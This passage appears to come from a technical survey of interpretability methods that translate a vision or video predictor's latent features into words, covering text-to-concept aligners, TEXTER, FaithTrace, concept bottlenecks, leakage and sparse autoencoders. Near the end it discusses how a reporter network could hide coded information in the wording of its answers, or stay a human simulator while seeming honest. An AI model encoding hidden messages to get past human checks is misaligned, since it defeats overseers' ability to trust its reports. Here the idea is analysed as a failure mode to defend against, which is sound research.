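The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the predictor encodes only speed, and three-quarters of the fast cars are red while three-quarters of the slow ones are blue. CLIP's average color value for a fast car is 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the aligner gives speed a weight of 0.3 on color. The text "a red car" then scores higher for every fast car, and a user might conclude that the predictor encodes color.

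The ideal aligner therefore behaves much like a human simulator that works from the predictor's features instead of the footage. It estimates the vector that CLIP would give the picture, which was shaped by captions. In the SmartVault, CLIP would probably give the real stone and the glass copy almost the same vector, so the copy's altered glint would have almost no weight in W.

The best offset b makes the aligner's output equal to ū + W(h − h̄), where ū and h̄ are the averages over the fitting photos. If the features have little to do with CLIP's vector for some picture, the output stays near ū, and the sentence that best suits an average ImageNet photo tends to score highest. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) subtracts an average image vector from each image vector and an average text vector from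 each text vector before comparing them. This removes that sentence's advantage and some of the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors.

### How much gets lost

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) calls an alignment faithful if no information is lost in mapping between the two spaces. Real aligners do lose some information. Canizales and colleagues mapped features into CLIP's space and back again with a second affine map, then checked the results with linear probes they had trained on labeled photos. For VGG19, an older image classifier, the reading for "horns" on one set of photos fell from 0.99 to 0.44, and the reading for "wings" rose from 0.00 to 0.33. Both moved toward the middle, as one would expect from maps that return averages. ResNet-18 lost less, with "horns" falling from 0.77 to 0.65 and "wings" rising from 0.11 to 0.18. Canizales and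 colleagues suggest that VGG19 did worse because its 4,096 features have to fit into CLIP's 512 numbers. The return map may also account for part of the loss.

The information an aligner keeps depends on the target it is fitted to. Moayeri and colleagues fitted one to sort photos into ImageNet's classes, using CLIP's vectors for the class names, instead of fitting it to imitate CLIP's image vectors. With the same image models, accuracy rose by about 5% on tests related to ImageNet and fell by about 11% on unrelated ones such as textures and shapes. Fitting to class names rewards the aligner only for keeping information that helps tell the classes apart. Similarly, fitting to CLIP's image vectors doesn't reward it for keeping the speed of a car.

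Yet the aligned models' results still reflect the predictor's own strengths and gaps. In the handwritten digit test, all the models shared the same text vectors, target and fitting photos. One of them, a ResNet trained to resist deliberately misleading images, scored about twice as high as the others, and that difference can only have come from its features. The aligned models also did far worse than CLIP, so the interface was not simply reproducing CLIP's answers.

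It is less clear that the predictors caused the gap on digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models may not encode what distinguishes one digit from another, since this is of little use for ImageNet. But Alain and Bengio's linear probes could classify handwritten digits well even from untrained layers, so it would be strange if trained models had lost nearly all of that information. The aligner may have failed to preserve it, since ImageNet's photos probably provide very little training on digits.

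The color result shows how an aligner can do better than the model it imitates. CLIP's vectors for red things may vary for reasons unrelated to the predictor's features. Averaging over inputs that the predictor doesn't distinguish removes some of this variation, and may leave a cleaner vector for "red" than CLIP's own. However, the result is weak evidence that this happened, because the test used only eleven patches.

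### TEXTER: describing what drives the decision

Even a perfect aligner would describe everything the features encode, whether or not the classifier used it. Someone who wants to know why the classifier labeled a photo "cat" may get the answer "cushions" because the cat is lying on some. In Chalmers's terms, text-to-concept addresses the information condition but not the use condition.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) tried to fix this with TEXTER, introduced in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. TEXTER generates an image of the features that mattered most to the decision, then runs text-to-concept on that image instead of the photo.

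1. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the features as a list eight times as long, in which at most a tenth of the entries differ from zero: z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre)). Training minimizes ‖h − W_dec z‖², so that the list still allows a good reconstruction of the features.
2. The software computes how much each entry contributed to the score F of the predicted class, by a method called integrated gradients: sⱼ = (zⱼ − z′ⱼ) × (1/M) Σₘ ∂F(z′ + (m/M)(z − z′))/∂zⱼ. The sum goes from m = 1 to M = 100, and the starting point z′ is all zeros. If F is a weighted sum, sⱼ is just the entry times its weight.
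3. It takes the six entries with the highest contributions and searches for a picture x* that activates them as strongly as possible: x* = argmax [Σⱼ zⱼ(x) − λR(x)], where the sum covers the six entries and R is a penalty that keeps the picture from looking too unnatural.
4. The aligner maps the features of x* into CLIP's space. The phrases with the highest cosine similarity to the result become the explanation.

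For the cat on the cushions, this gave "whisker spots." Because the contributions depend on the class, TEXTER can also explain classes the classifier did not predict. When one classifier misclassified a water snake as a stick insect, TEXTER produced "slender antennae" for the insect and "slithering through vegetation" for the snake.

Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the classifiers assigned the artificial pictures to the same class as the original photos. ResNet-50 did so for 83% of the pictures with the sparse autoencoder and 92% without it. For a standard vision transformer (ViT), the autoencoder raised the figure from 11% to 99%. The pictures therefore usually contain enough information to produce the same decision, although this doesn't prove that the classifier reached its decision on the photo in the same way.

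The evidence for the phrases is weaker. TEXTER's phrases matched the artificial pictures better than text-to-concept's did, but TEXTER selects phrases for that match. Text-to-concept's phrases matched the original photos better on every model. A further test located the region that each phrase referred to and measured how the class's probability changed as that region was added or removed. TEXTER scored best, but its margin for ResNet-50 was small. When regions were added, it scored 0.490, compared with 0.481 for text-to-concept and 0.482 for phrases picked at random. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that similarity measures don't test whether an explanation reflects the evidence that the classifier used.

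### FaithTrace: scoring a phrase by its effect

In May 2026, the same team introduced FaithTrace, a method that does not use the artificial picture (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026, *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*). It ranks a phrase by how the class score changes when the features move toward that phrase.

Let v be the phrase's vector, scaled to length 1, and û the aligned vector Wh + b, also scaled to length 1. Their similarity is s = û·v. The direction in which the features must move to raise s fastest is its gradient,

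d = Wᵀ(v − sû) / ‖Wh + b‖

The bracket contains the part of the phrase's vector that is at right angles to the picture's, and Wᵀ carries it back into the classifier's own feature space. After scaling d to length 1, which gives d̂, the influence of the phrase is

I = F(h + εd̂) − F(h) ≈ ε ∇F(h)·d̂

for a small step ε. The quantity ∇F(h)·d̂ is a directional derivative, the rate at which the class score changes as the features move in the phrase's direction. FaithTrace picks the phrases for which it is highest.

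Suppose a bird classifier has two features, and its score for "brambling" has the gradient (3, −1). If "orange mottled plumage" gives the direction (0.8, 0.6), its influence is 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8. If "feeding on ground" gives (0, 1), its influence is −1. The bird in the photo may well be feeding on the ground, but moving the features further in that direction would lower the "brambling" score. On a real photo of a brambling, FaithTrace selected the plumage phrase, while the two older methods selected phrases about feeding and birdseed.

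Yamauchi and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photos. The table shows how often the top phrase had a negative influence, meaning it lowered the score of the class it was supposed to explain.

| Classifier | Random phrase | Text-to-concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 39.0% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 35.4% | 29.9% | 2.3% |
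| ViT | 62.1% | 42.1% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 78.7% | 48.7% | 62.5% | 4.2% |

In the results for the older methods, the phrase that CLIP rates as the best match for an image often pushes the classifier away from its own decision. TEXTER usually does better, but on DINO ViT-S/8 it does worse than the method it was meant to fix.

FaithTrace's own column is much less informative, because FaithTrace chooses phrases by the same score that the table reports. Its top phrase can score negative only if every phrase on the list does, so the 3.6% for ResNet-50 is the share of photos for which no phrase on the list had a positive score.

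The high figures for random phrases also need an explanation, since other models had written all these phrases to suit the predicted class. The gap between CLIP's image and text vectors may explain them. Every phrase lies on the text side, so every direction d may share a component that points away from images in general, which could lower the score of almost any class. If so, a negative influence doesn't by itself show that a phrase describes evidence against the class, although comparisons between phrases would still be informative.

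Yamauchi and colleagues also moved the features by larger amounts, up to 32% of their length, and measured the classifier's confidence in the class relative to its closest rival. FaithTrace again did best on all five classifiers. This test can detect a phrase that raises confidence in a rival class more than in the predicted one, but it uses the same directions, so it can't show whether a direction matches the meaning of its phrase. To check that, they generated pictures whose features matched a point far along d̂. The pictures for "vibrant blue plumage" contained blue, feather-like shapes. This is encouraging, but they show only a few such pictures.

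### A test with a planted answer

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024), an earlier method, provides better evidence for the general approach. It finds a concept's direction in the classifier's feature space by mapping a sentence's CLIP-style vector directly into that space. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced the use of directional derivatives for concepts, needed example pictures of each concept to find its direction.

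Nicolson and colleagues tested the method on a classifier with a known fault. They trained the classifier on chest x-rays, leaving out every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so it could diagnose a collapsed lung by looking for a device. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from clinical reports by their influence on this diagnosis. Of the top 50, 44 referred to support devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on all the x-rays.

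The researchers knew what the first classifier had probably learned because they had planted it, so this result doesn't depend on the method's own score. But the fault was easy to put into words, since radiologists often mention tubes. The 13 sentences for the normal classifier are also hard to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues list three possible causes of such unexpected sentences but could not tell which was responsible: the classifier may really use those features, the map between the spaces may be imperfect, or the gradient may be noisy.

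### What no phrase can reach

FaithTrace can't recover features the aligner has dropped. Every direction d is Wᵀ times a vector, so a feature with no weight in W is absent from every direction. In the car example, a classifier could decide entirely by speed, and every phrase would still have zero influence, including "a fast car."

A related problem is that deleting a concept from the aligned vector may not remove it from the classifier's features. Canizales and colleagues delete a concept, map the vector back to those features and check whether the classifier's decision changes. In one test, they removed "wheels" from photos that showed wheels. A probe for wheels, trained on labeled photos, read 0.92 before the procedure and 0.79 after it. Removing "ears," which the photos did not show, lowered the wheels reading to 0.84, so most of the drop had little to do with wheels. The rest of the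 vector presumably still indicated a car, and a return map that works with averages would restore a typical car's wheels. The classifier may therefore still depend on a concept even if deleting it this way doesn't change the decision.

The candidate phrases are another limit. For each photo, TEXTER and FaithTrace choose from 130. GPT-3.5, a language model, writes 100 of them from the class name alone, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, writes the other 30 from the photo and the class name. Neither model has access to the classifier's features, so the list contains phrases that someone describing the photo or class might think of. These include sounds, such as "distinctive ribbit sound," which text-to-concept picked for a photo of a bullfrog.

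Such a list can be useful when a classifier relies on something that people mention. One classifier labeled a jay as a little blue heron, and FaithTrace's top phrase was "wetland habitat." Most training photos of that heron show wetlands, so the background may well have caused the mistake. If the cause had been a faint pattern from the camera's sensor, neither model would have been likely to produce a phrase for it, and FaithTrace would still have returned the best of the phrases available.

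## Reading the predictor through a fixed list of named concepts

TEXTER and FaithTrace search for words to describe a decision that a classifier has already made from unnamed features. In a concept bottleneck, the designers instead choose a list of named concepts in advance, and the model must score each input on every concept and decide from those scores alone. If it grades a knee x-ray as severe arthritis, a doctor can check how high it scored "bone spurs."

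This design forces all information that influences the decision through named scores, but it doesn't control what information each score carries. A score labeled "bone spurs" can carry anything that helps the decision, whether or not it relates to bone spurs.

### From input to concepts to decision

Koh and colleagues write the model as ŷ = D(G(x)). Here x is the input, G turns it into concept scores, and D turns the scores into the final answer ŷ. They build G by resizing one layer of an ordinary image network so that it has exactly one number per concept. Training needs examples with both the correct answer y and a label c for every concept. They compare three ways of using them:

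- Independent training fits G to the concept labels and fits D to the true concept labels. D receives G's imperfect scores only once the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits G first, then trains D on the scores that G produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimizing

Σᵢ [ L_Y(D(G(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(Gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

L_Y is the error in the final answer for example i, L_C is the error in concept j, and λ sets how much weight the concept errors get. As λ approaches zero, the result is an ordinary classifier with concept names attached to one of its layers. As λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training.

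On knee x-rays, the joint and sequential bottlenecks graded arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 grades compared with 0.441. The other test used CUB, a set of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing color and beak shape. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the joint bottleneck 19.9%, and the independent and sequential ones about 24%. All three bottlenecks got 3% to 3.4% of the concepts wrong.

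A person can also correct a concept by hand. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can lower that score, and D recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network. A correction can help without the concept causing the diagnosis, because it only changes a number in the model. For example, correcting a score for swelling could improve the grade even if swelling were only a side effect of arthritis. But D must have learned to use the score in the sense the radiologist intends.

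### A bottleneck on a frozen predictor

Training a network on concept labels creates a new model, which may differ from the one researchers wanted to understand. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes for the bird concepts on the ordinary network, the probes got 9.3% wrong, about three times the bottlenecks' error. The bottlenecks encoded the concepts better because they were trained to predict them.

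A post-hoc bottleneck avoids this by leaving the predictor frozen. If h is the vector of the predictor's features, the model becomes ŷ = D(G(h)). G computes the concept scores, usually with a single linear layer, which amounts to one linear probe per concept. D is a new classifier for a task the researchers choose. A video model such as V-JEPA 2 was not trained to classify bird species, so a species prediction would come from D, and only the concept scores could describe the predictor.

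The probes still need concept labels, which few datasets have. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways around the shortage. Researchers can train G on another dataset that has concept labels, such as Broden, and then apply it to their own pictures. Or they can use a vision-language model to produce surrogate labels for their own pictures, in one of three ways. They can use CLIP's similarity between the picture and the concept's name. They can use Grounding DINO, which searches a picture for whatever a text prompt names, and mark the concept as present if the detection is confident enough. Or they can ask a vision-language model whether the concept is in the picture and use the probability that it answers yes as the label.

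Surrogate labels are easy to obtain but often differ from human labels. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that they can differ considerably from expert labels even when experts wrote the concept descriptions. They also found that bottleneck models could often get the final answer right even when their concepts were poor.

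### Leakage

Leakage is information that a concept score carries beyond what the concept's name says. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it with mutual information. I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer to begin with. For concept i, with true value cᵢ and score ĉᵢ, the leakage about the task is

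max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

This measure is zero if the score gives no more information about the answer than the true concept does. A similar formula, with another concept's score in place of the answer, measures how much information two scores share beyond the natural correlation between their concepts.

Suppose a model has to tell four equally common birds apart, and one of its concepts is "curved beak."

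| Bird | Curved beak | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis | Yes | 0.9 |
| Curlew | Yes | 0.8 |
| Heron | No | 0.2 |
| Kingfisher | No | 0.1 |

With a cutoff at 0.5, the score classifies every beak correctly. The uncertainty about the species is 2 bits, and knowing whether the beak is curved removes 1 bit. But the score has a different value for each bird, so it removes both bits. The leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, and D can identify all four species from a single concept that should only divide them in half.

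Suppose a user checks a photo of a curlew, confirms that its beak is curved, and sets the score to 1. D has learned that the highest scores belong to ibises, so this accurate edit changes its prediction from curlew to ibis.

Independent training prevents D from learning such a code, because D trains only on zeros and ones. Moreau and colleagues report that independent training tends to keep leakage low but reduces accuracy on the task, which agrees with the bird results above.

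### Why meaningless concepts work too

Leakage can be so complete that the concepts need no meaning at all. Suppose a predictor has two features, h₁ and h₂, and someone makes up two scores at random:

"red wing" = 2h₁ + h₂

"curved beak" = h₁ − h₂

If the features h₁ and h₂ are 3 and 1, the scores are 7 and 2. Adding the scores and dividing by 3 gives h₁ = 3. Subtracting twice the second score from the first and dividing by 3 gives h₂ = 1. A classifier that takes the scores as input can therefore do anything that a classifier on the features could do, without using the concepts of wings or beaks.

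Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the predictor has d features, but these always lie in a flat region with only m dimensions, so that h = Uz for a fixed matrix U and a shorter vector z of m numbers. Let P be a random matrix that produces K scores, ĉ = Ph = PUz. If K is at least m, the matrix PU almost certainly has an inverse from the left, (PU)⁺, and

h = U(PU)⁺ĉ

D can apply this formula and then make the same decision as the original classifier. The proof assumes the original classifier is linear. If the features lie on a curved surface instead, a known theorem suggests that the number of random scores needed grows linearly with the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with d. D may then have to be nonlinear to undo the scrambling.

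In practice, a linear D was enough. Schmalwasser and colleagues froze random projections of various sizes and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck as the number of random scores increased. Bottlenecks with real concepts, from Broden or surrogate labels, did only marginally better than random ones of the same size. High accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

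### A test with known concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues checked the meanings directly using *Elements*, a synthetic dataset in which every object has a known shape, color and texture. They trained a small network to recognize objects in pictures with several objects, froze it, and added bottlenecks to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes, such as "red striped square."

They then applied two classifiers to the same concept scores. The first was the usual D, which learns from the scores. The second was a fixed rule that uses the true relation between concepts and classes, so it works only if the score for "red" really indicates red.

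| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Trained classifier | Rule using true meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
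| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, an image model used with a text encoder | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every row, so a developer who looked only at its accuracy would see no difference between the first row and the last. With Grounding DINO's labels, the rule was barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right 3% of the time.

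The 85% concept accuracy in that row probably overstates how useful the scores are. An object has only one shape, one color and one texture, so most of the concepts are absent from any picture. Grounding DINO learned from natural photos and rarely detected these concepts in plain shapes on a white background. The scores therefore probably meant "absent" nearly every time, which would make them right for most concepts but useless for identifying anything. Concept accuracy can also understate how useful the scores are. In the second row, only 70% of the concepts were right but the rule scored 99%, presumably because the scores were in the right order even where they fell on the wrong side of the cutoff.

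Concepts learned from a borrowed dataset can fail on new pictures even if the dataset's labels are perfect, as in the fourth row. That bottleneck learned "striped" from abstract striped patterns and got 98% of concepts right on similar patterns, but the directions it learned in feature space did not pick out striped objects. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate this risk by training another classifier to tell the features of the borrowed pictures from those of the new ones. If its error rate is ε, the distance between the two sets is roughly 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Across pairs of datasets, this distance correlated above 0.9 with the accuracy lost in moving from one to the other. The estimate requires no concept labels for the new pictures, so researchers could use it on a real predictor.

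Predicting the concepts accurately did not prevent leakage. The bottleneck in the first row got every concept right, but its trained classifier scored worse on an existing leakage measure than those in the next three rows. Concept scores can be perfectly accurate and still carry information beyond the named concepts, and D will use that information if it improves its predictions.

### Which labeling mistakes the bottleneck learns

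Schmalwasser and colleagues use a short derivation to explain why wrong labels from CLIP did so much damage while random noise did so little.

Let c* be the true label of a concept, c̃ the surrogate label, and ĉ the score that G computes from the features. With the usual losses for a linear layer, training adjusts the weight of feature hⱼ until

E[(ĉ − c̃)hⱼ] = 0

where E is the average over all pictures. If the labels had been true, training would have stopped where E[(ĉ − c*)hⱼ] = 0. At the weights that the surrogate labels produced, this quantity is

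E[(ĉ − c*)hⱼ] = E[(ĉ − c̃)hⱼ] + E[(c̃ − c*)hⱼ]

The first term on the right is zero, because training has finished. So the weights are also the best ones for the true labels exactly when

E[(c̃ − c*)hⱼ] = 0 for every feature j

The labeling errors must be unrelated to everything the features encode. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a bottleneck faithful if it fits the true concept labels as well as possible. Such a bottleneck in effect works like a set of linear probes trained on correct labels, and shows what a linear readout can recover from the predictor's state.

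Suppose a predictor has one feature for boats and one for water, each equal to 1 or 0, and a careless labeler writes "boat" whenever there is water.

| Photos | Boat | Water | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | Yes | Boat |
| 10 (on trailers) | Yes | No | No boat |
| 20 | No | Yes | Boat |
| 40 | No | No | No boat |

The labels are right for 70 of the 100 photos. The product of the label error and the water feature averages 20/100 = 0.2, so the condition fails. Training gives water a weight of 1 and boats a weight of 0, which fits the labels perfectly. The predictor encodes boats without mistakes, but the score called "boat" measures water.

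Another labeler understands boats but gets a random quarter of the photos wrong. The average label is then 0.75 for photos with a boat and 0.25 for photos without one, whether or not they show water. The fitted score is 0.25 + 0.5 × boat, and a cutoff at 0.5 classifies every photo correctly. These errors also violate the condition. A quarter of the 40 boat photos have the label "no boat," so the average error times the boat feature is −10/100 = −0.1, the same as for the careless labeler. But these errors only move the scores toward 0.5. Errors do serious damage when they depend on something other than the concept itself and the predictor encodes that other thing.

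Human mistakes are usually of this kind. The SmartVault's describer mistakes glass for diamond because the glass sparkles, and the predictor encodes sparkle, so the score for "diamond" becomes a score for sparkle. More labels from the same describer would not help, because they would have the same average error.

These errors are hard to measure on real data because doing so requires the true concepts. The average correlation is also a poor guide by itself. It was lowest for Grounding DINO, at 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that this criterion favors Grounding DINO, but the true rule did worst on the scores produced from Grounding DINO's labels.

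### Bird concepts without the bird parts

Human labels can cause the same problem on real photos. One crowd worker labeled each photo in CUB, and the labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crow photos were labeled as showing black wings, every crow photo got that label. A photo that shows only a bird's head therefore also has labels for the tail.

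In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species labels agree with the marks for individual photos only about 82% of the time. A model can get every species label right by recognizing the species and looking up its entry, without checking the wings. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the marks alone, the best identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while popular bottlenecks exceed 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict limit, because the marks contain errors and an image may show finer differences than a yes or no can record, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

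Much of the information in the concept scores came from parts of the picture that had little to do with the concept. Saralajew and colleagues built bottlenecks in which each score depended on one small patch of the photo, then trained a linear classifier to identify the species from the scores. Its accuracy fell from 72% with a standard network to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide. With concept labels assigned per species, the score peaked near the right part of the bird for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model was mostly using the head to score the body, wings and tail. With labels assigned per photo, the figures were 59% and 46%.

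They also blurred the relevant part of the bird and measured how the scores changed in a concept embedding model, a kind of bottleneck that gives each concept a vector as well as a visible score. The score for the blurred part fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The visible scores therefore did not reflect changes that affected the decision. They were more like a field guide's entry for the species than a description of the bird in the photo. A human simulator would also produce such scores if its describer had written the labels from a field guide.

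### Random words in place of concept names

Another test keeps the labeling process but makes the concept names meaningless. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept names for CUB with phrases such as "bird pizza." They included the word "bird" so that the labeling model would be more likely to find the concept in at least some photos.

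The first test used an existing method in which Grounding DINO looks for each concept only in photos of the species it belongs to. With random words as the concepts, the bottleneck nearly matched the original network's 76.7% accuracy, although one or two concepts accounted for at least 95% of a typical decision. If the detector looks for "bird pizza" only in photos of cardinals, every photo labeled positive shows a cardinal, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species.

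When the detector looked for every concept in every photo, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random words. Real concepts now did slightly better than random words, as long as each decision relied on few concepts. De Santis and colleagues found a clearer advantage for their own method, which names concepts discovered inside the network, when three to five concepts accounted for most of a decision. With ten or more, random words did about as well. Limiting the number of concepts per decision therefore reduces leakage but does not remove it, because even then random words were far more accurate than guessing.

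The real names did worse than this comparison suggests, because the labels behind them were also doubtful. De Santis and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to label concepts for their method. On a sample of bird photos, its labels matched the crowd workers' 69% of the time when it received 25 photos at once and 74% when it received them one at a time. Crowd workers' mistakes surely explain some of the disagreement, but how much is unknown.

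### When correct answers make the model worse

The curlew example suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the true concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) ran it in *Measuring What Matters*, using generated pictures of two types of fictional robots that differ in body features such as foot shape. With true labels for the relevant concepts, a standard bottleneck classified 84.5% of the robots correctly. Correcting all the concepts it was uncertain about raised this to 92.0%.

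With labels from CLIP, the same kind of correction lowered the bottleneck's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to chance. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own scores to yes or no, which changed none of its answers. Accuracy still dropped by a similar amount, so D must have been relying on the exact size of the scores, which any correction destroys, even if the correction is right. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets.

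Anyone with a post-hoc bottleneck can run this check, since rounding requires no labels. A large drop is good evidence of leakage, but a small drop does not rule it out, because rounded scores can also leak. In CUB, a species' list of yes and no answers can identify it, even if the model inferred every answer from the shape of the head.

### The case for leakage

The robot experiments also show why someone might want leakage. In one version, the list of concepts covered only six of the ten kinds of feet, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. Correcting every listed concept could not supply the missing ones, so the standard bottleneck was right about only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

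Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that nearly all real lists are incomplete in this way. The missing information is I(Y; X | C), where X is the input, Y the answer and C the true concepts. This is what the input still reveals about the answer once all the concepts are known. A bottleneck that passes on only the concepts cannot use this information, however well its designers train it.

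Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra part of the representation supplies the missing information and each concept has its own part that a user can change without destroying the rest. To encourage this, training adds a loss equal to the error in the final answer after the software sets every concept to its true value. This loss trains D to use corrected concepts together with the rest of the representation.

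The main test used only 22 of the bird concepts. One model had these 22 scores plus 500 unnamed, unconstrained numbers, and it identified 73.3% of the birds. An independent bottleneck with only the 22 concepts identified 47.6%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting concepts by hand still helped the model with the unnamed numbers. On average, 4.3 of that model's five largest final-layer weights for a species were on the same concepts as in the independent bottleneck. Two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting weights had an average of 4.5 concepts in common.

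This is a strong argument for allowing leakage in a classifier that people want to use and correct. But the benefit depends on training, since several leaky models trained without the extra loss hardly improved when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also grants that the named concepts explain only part of a leaky model's decision, and that worries about such models learning misleading shortcuts are legitimate, but replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list. This reply seems too lenient, because a bottleneck without leakage may be inaccurate, but its scores do account for its decisions.

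The argument is weaker for someone who wants to find out what a predictor has learned. The model with 500 unnamed numbers classified about 26 percentage points more of the birds correctly, so most of that improvement must come from information that is never expressed in words. A gap like this can be used to measure how much the list leaves out, but not to identify what is missing.

### Making the predictor depend on the answers

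A post-hoc bottleneck is added after the predictor has been trained, so the predictor is never penalized for wrong concept scores. Varma, Kumar and a co-author proposed a way to change this in a prize-winning entry on eliciting latent knowledge. Their design splits the predictor into two networks. One, the reporter, processes the first part of a video and answers questions about it in ordinary language. The other predicts the rest of the video, and can get information about the first part only by asking the reporter questions. Both networks are rewarded for better predictions, and the reporter is also trained on people's answers to keep its language close to theirs.

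After a subtle swap in the SmartVault, a human simulator would answer that the diamond is still there. The second network would then predict a diamond's glint and get the later frames slightly wrong. A direct translator would mention the swap, which would improve the prediction. This method therefore rewards true answers about the scene even where people's labels are mistaken, unlike any of the interfaces described so far.

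But a coded answer earns the same reward. The reporter could answer "Yes" when the stone is a diamond and "Yes, it is" when it is glass. People would accept both answers, and the second network would soon learn what each one meant. If each answer has eight acceptable wordings, its wording can carry 3 extra bits, so 20 answers can carry 60. Varma and Kumar list such hidden codes as a counterexample to their own proposal. They also note that the second network could just ask what the input was and work out the rest itself, which would let the reporter remain a human simulator.

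They suggest penalties for long or unpredictable answers and for questions and answers that don't sound human. In reply to a comment, they say a penalty on unpredictability should discourage simple codes, such as variation in wording or arbitrary answers to questions people can't judge. This assumes that coded answers are less predictable than true ones. They agree that this penalty doesn't solve the general problem. The penalties might also make the predictions worse if a good prediction needs more detail than short answers can hold.

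The experiments with bottlenecks suggest that the danger is more than theoretical. When Saralajew and colleagues added joint training on bird species to their small-patch model, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying species from the model's concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while the accuracy of the concepts fell from 90% to 71%. Rewarding the final answer was enough to make the scores match their named concepts less well, without anyone designing a code. Words carry less information than exact numbers, so a code in words may be harder to learn, but training would reward it just as directly.

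Leakage therefore defeats the proposal in its basic form, because the training signal meant to favor honest answers rewards coded ones equally. A version of the rounding test, in which each answer is replaced with a paraphrase to see whether the predictions get worse, would catch some codes. It would miss a code made of arbitrary yes and no answers to questions that people can't check, which are the questions the reporter is needed for.

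Keeping the model that writes the text out of the training is one way to remove this incentive. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) have a multimodal language model caption the pictures, then train a classifier on the captions alone. They describe this as free of leakage by construction, and the classifier does not receive visual features that the captions don't name. If the captioning model is not rewarded for the classifier's success, training does not push it to develop a code. But the captioning model also has no access to any other predictor's latent state, and training does not push it to mention a glint that a person would overlook.

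## Finding the predictor's own features first and naming them afterwards

A concept bottleneck can score only the concepts on its designers' list. Researchers can instead search the latent state for patterns that recur across many inputs, then look for words to describe them. The search uses no text, so people's descriptions can't affect which patterns it finds, but they can greatly affect the names.

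### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for the first step is a sparse autoencoder, the network in TEXTER that rewrites the latent state as a longer list whose entries are mostly zero. TEXTER used it to explain single decisions, but here each entry needs a name that holds for every input. Researchers call these entries features, and this section does too, while "latent state" means the predictor's own vector h.

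The autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each feature has an activation, which is its entry in f, and a direction, which is its column in W_dec. The reconstruction ĥ adds up the directions in proportion to their activations, plus a fixed offset. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, train theirs to minimize

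‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards low activations, so the network uses few features at a time. Other versions, like TEXTER's, drop the second term and keep only the k highest activations.

Suppose the latent state has two numbers and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no offset and λ = 0.1. Here are three ways to reconstruct the latent state (3, 4):

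| Activations | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
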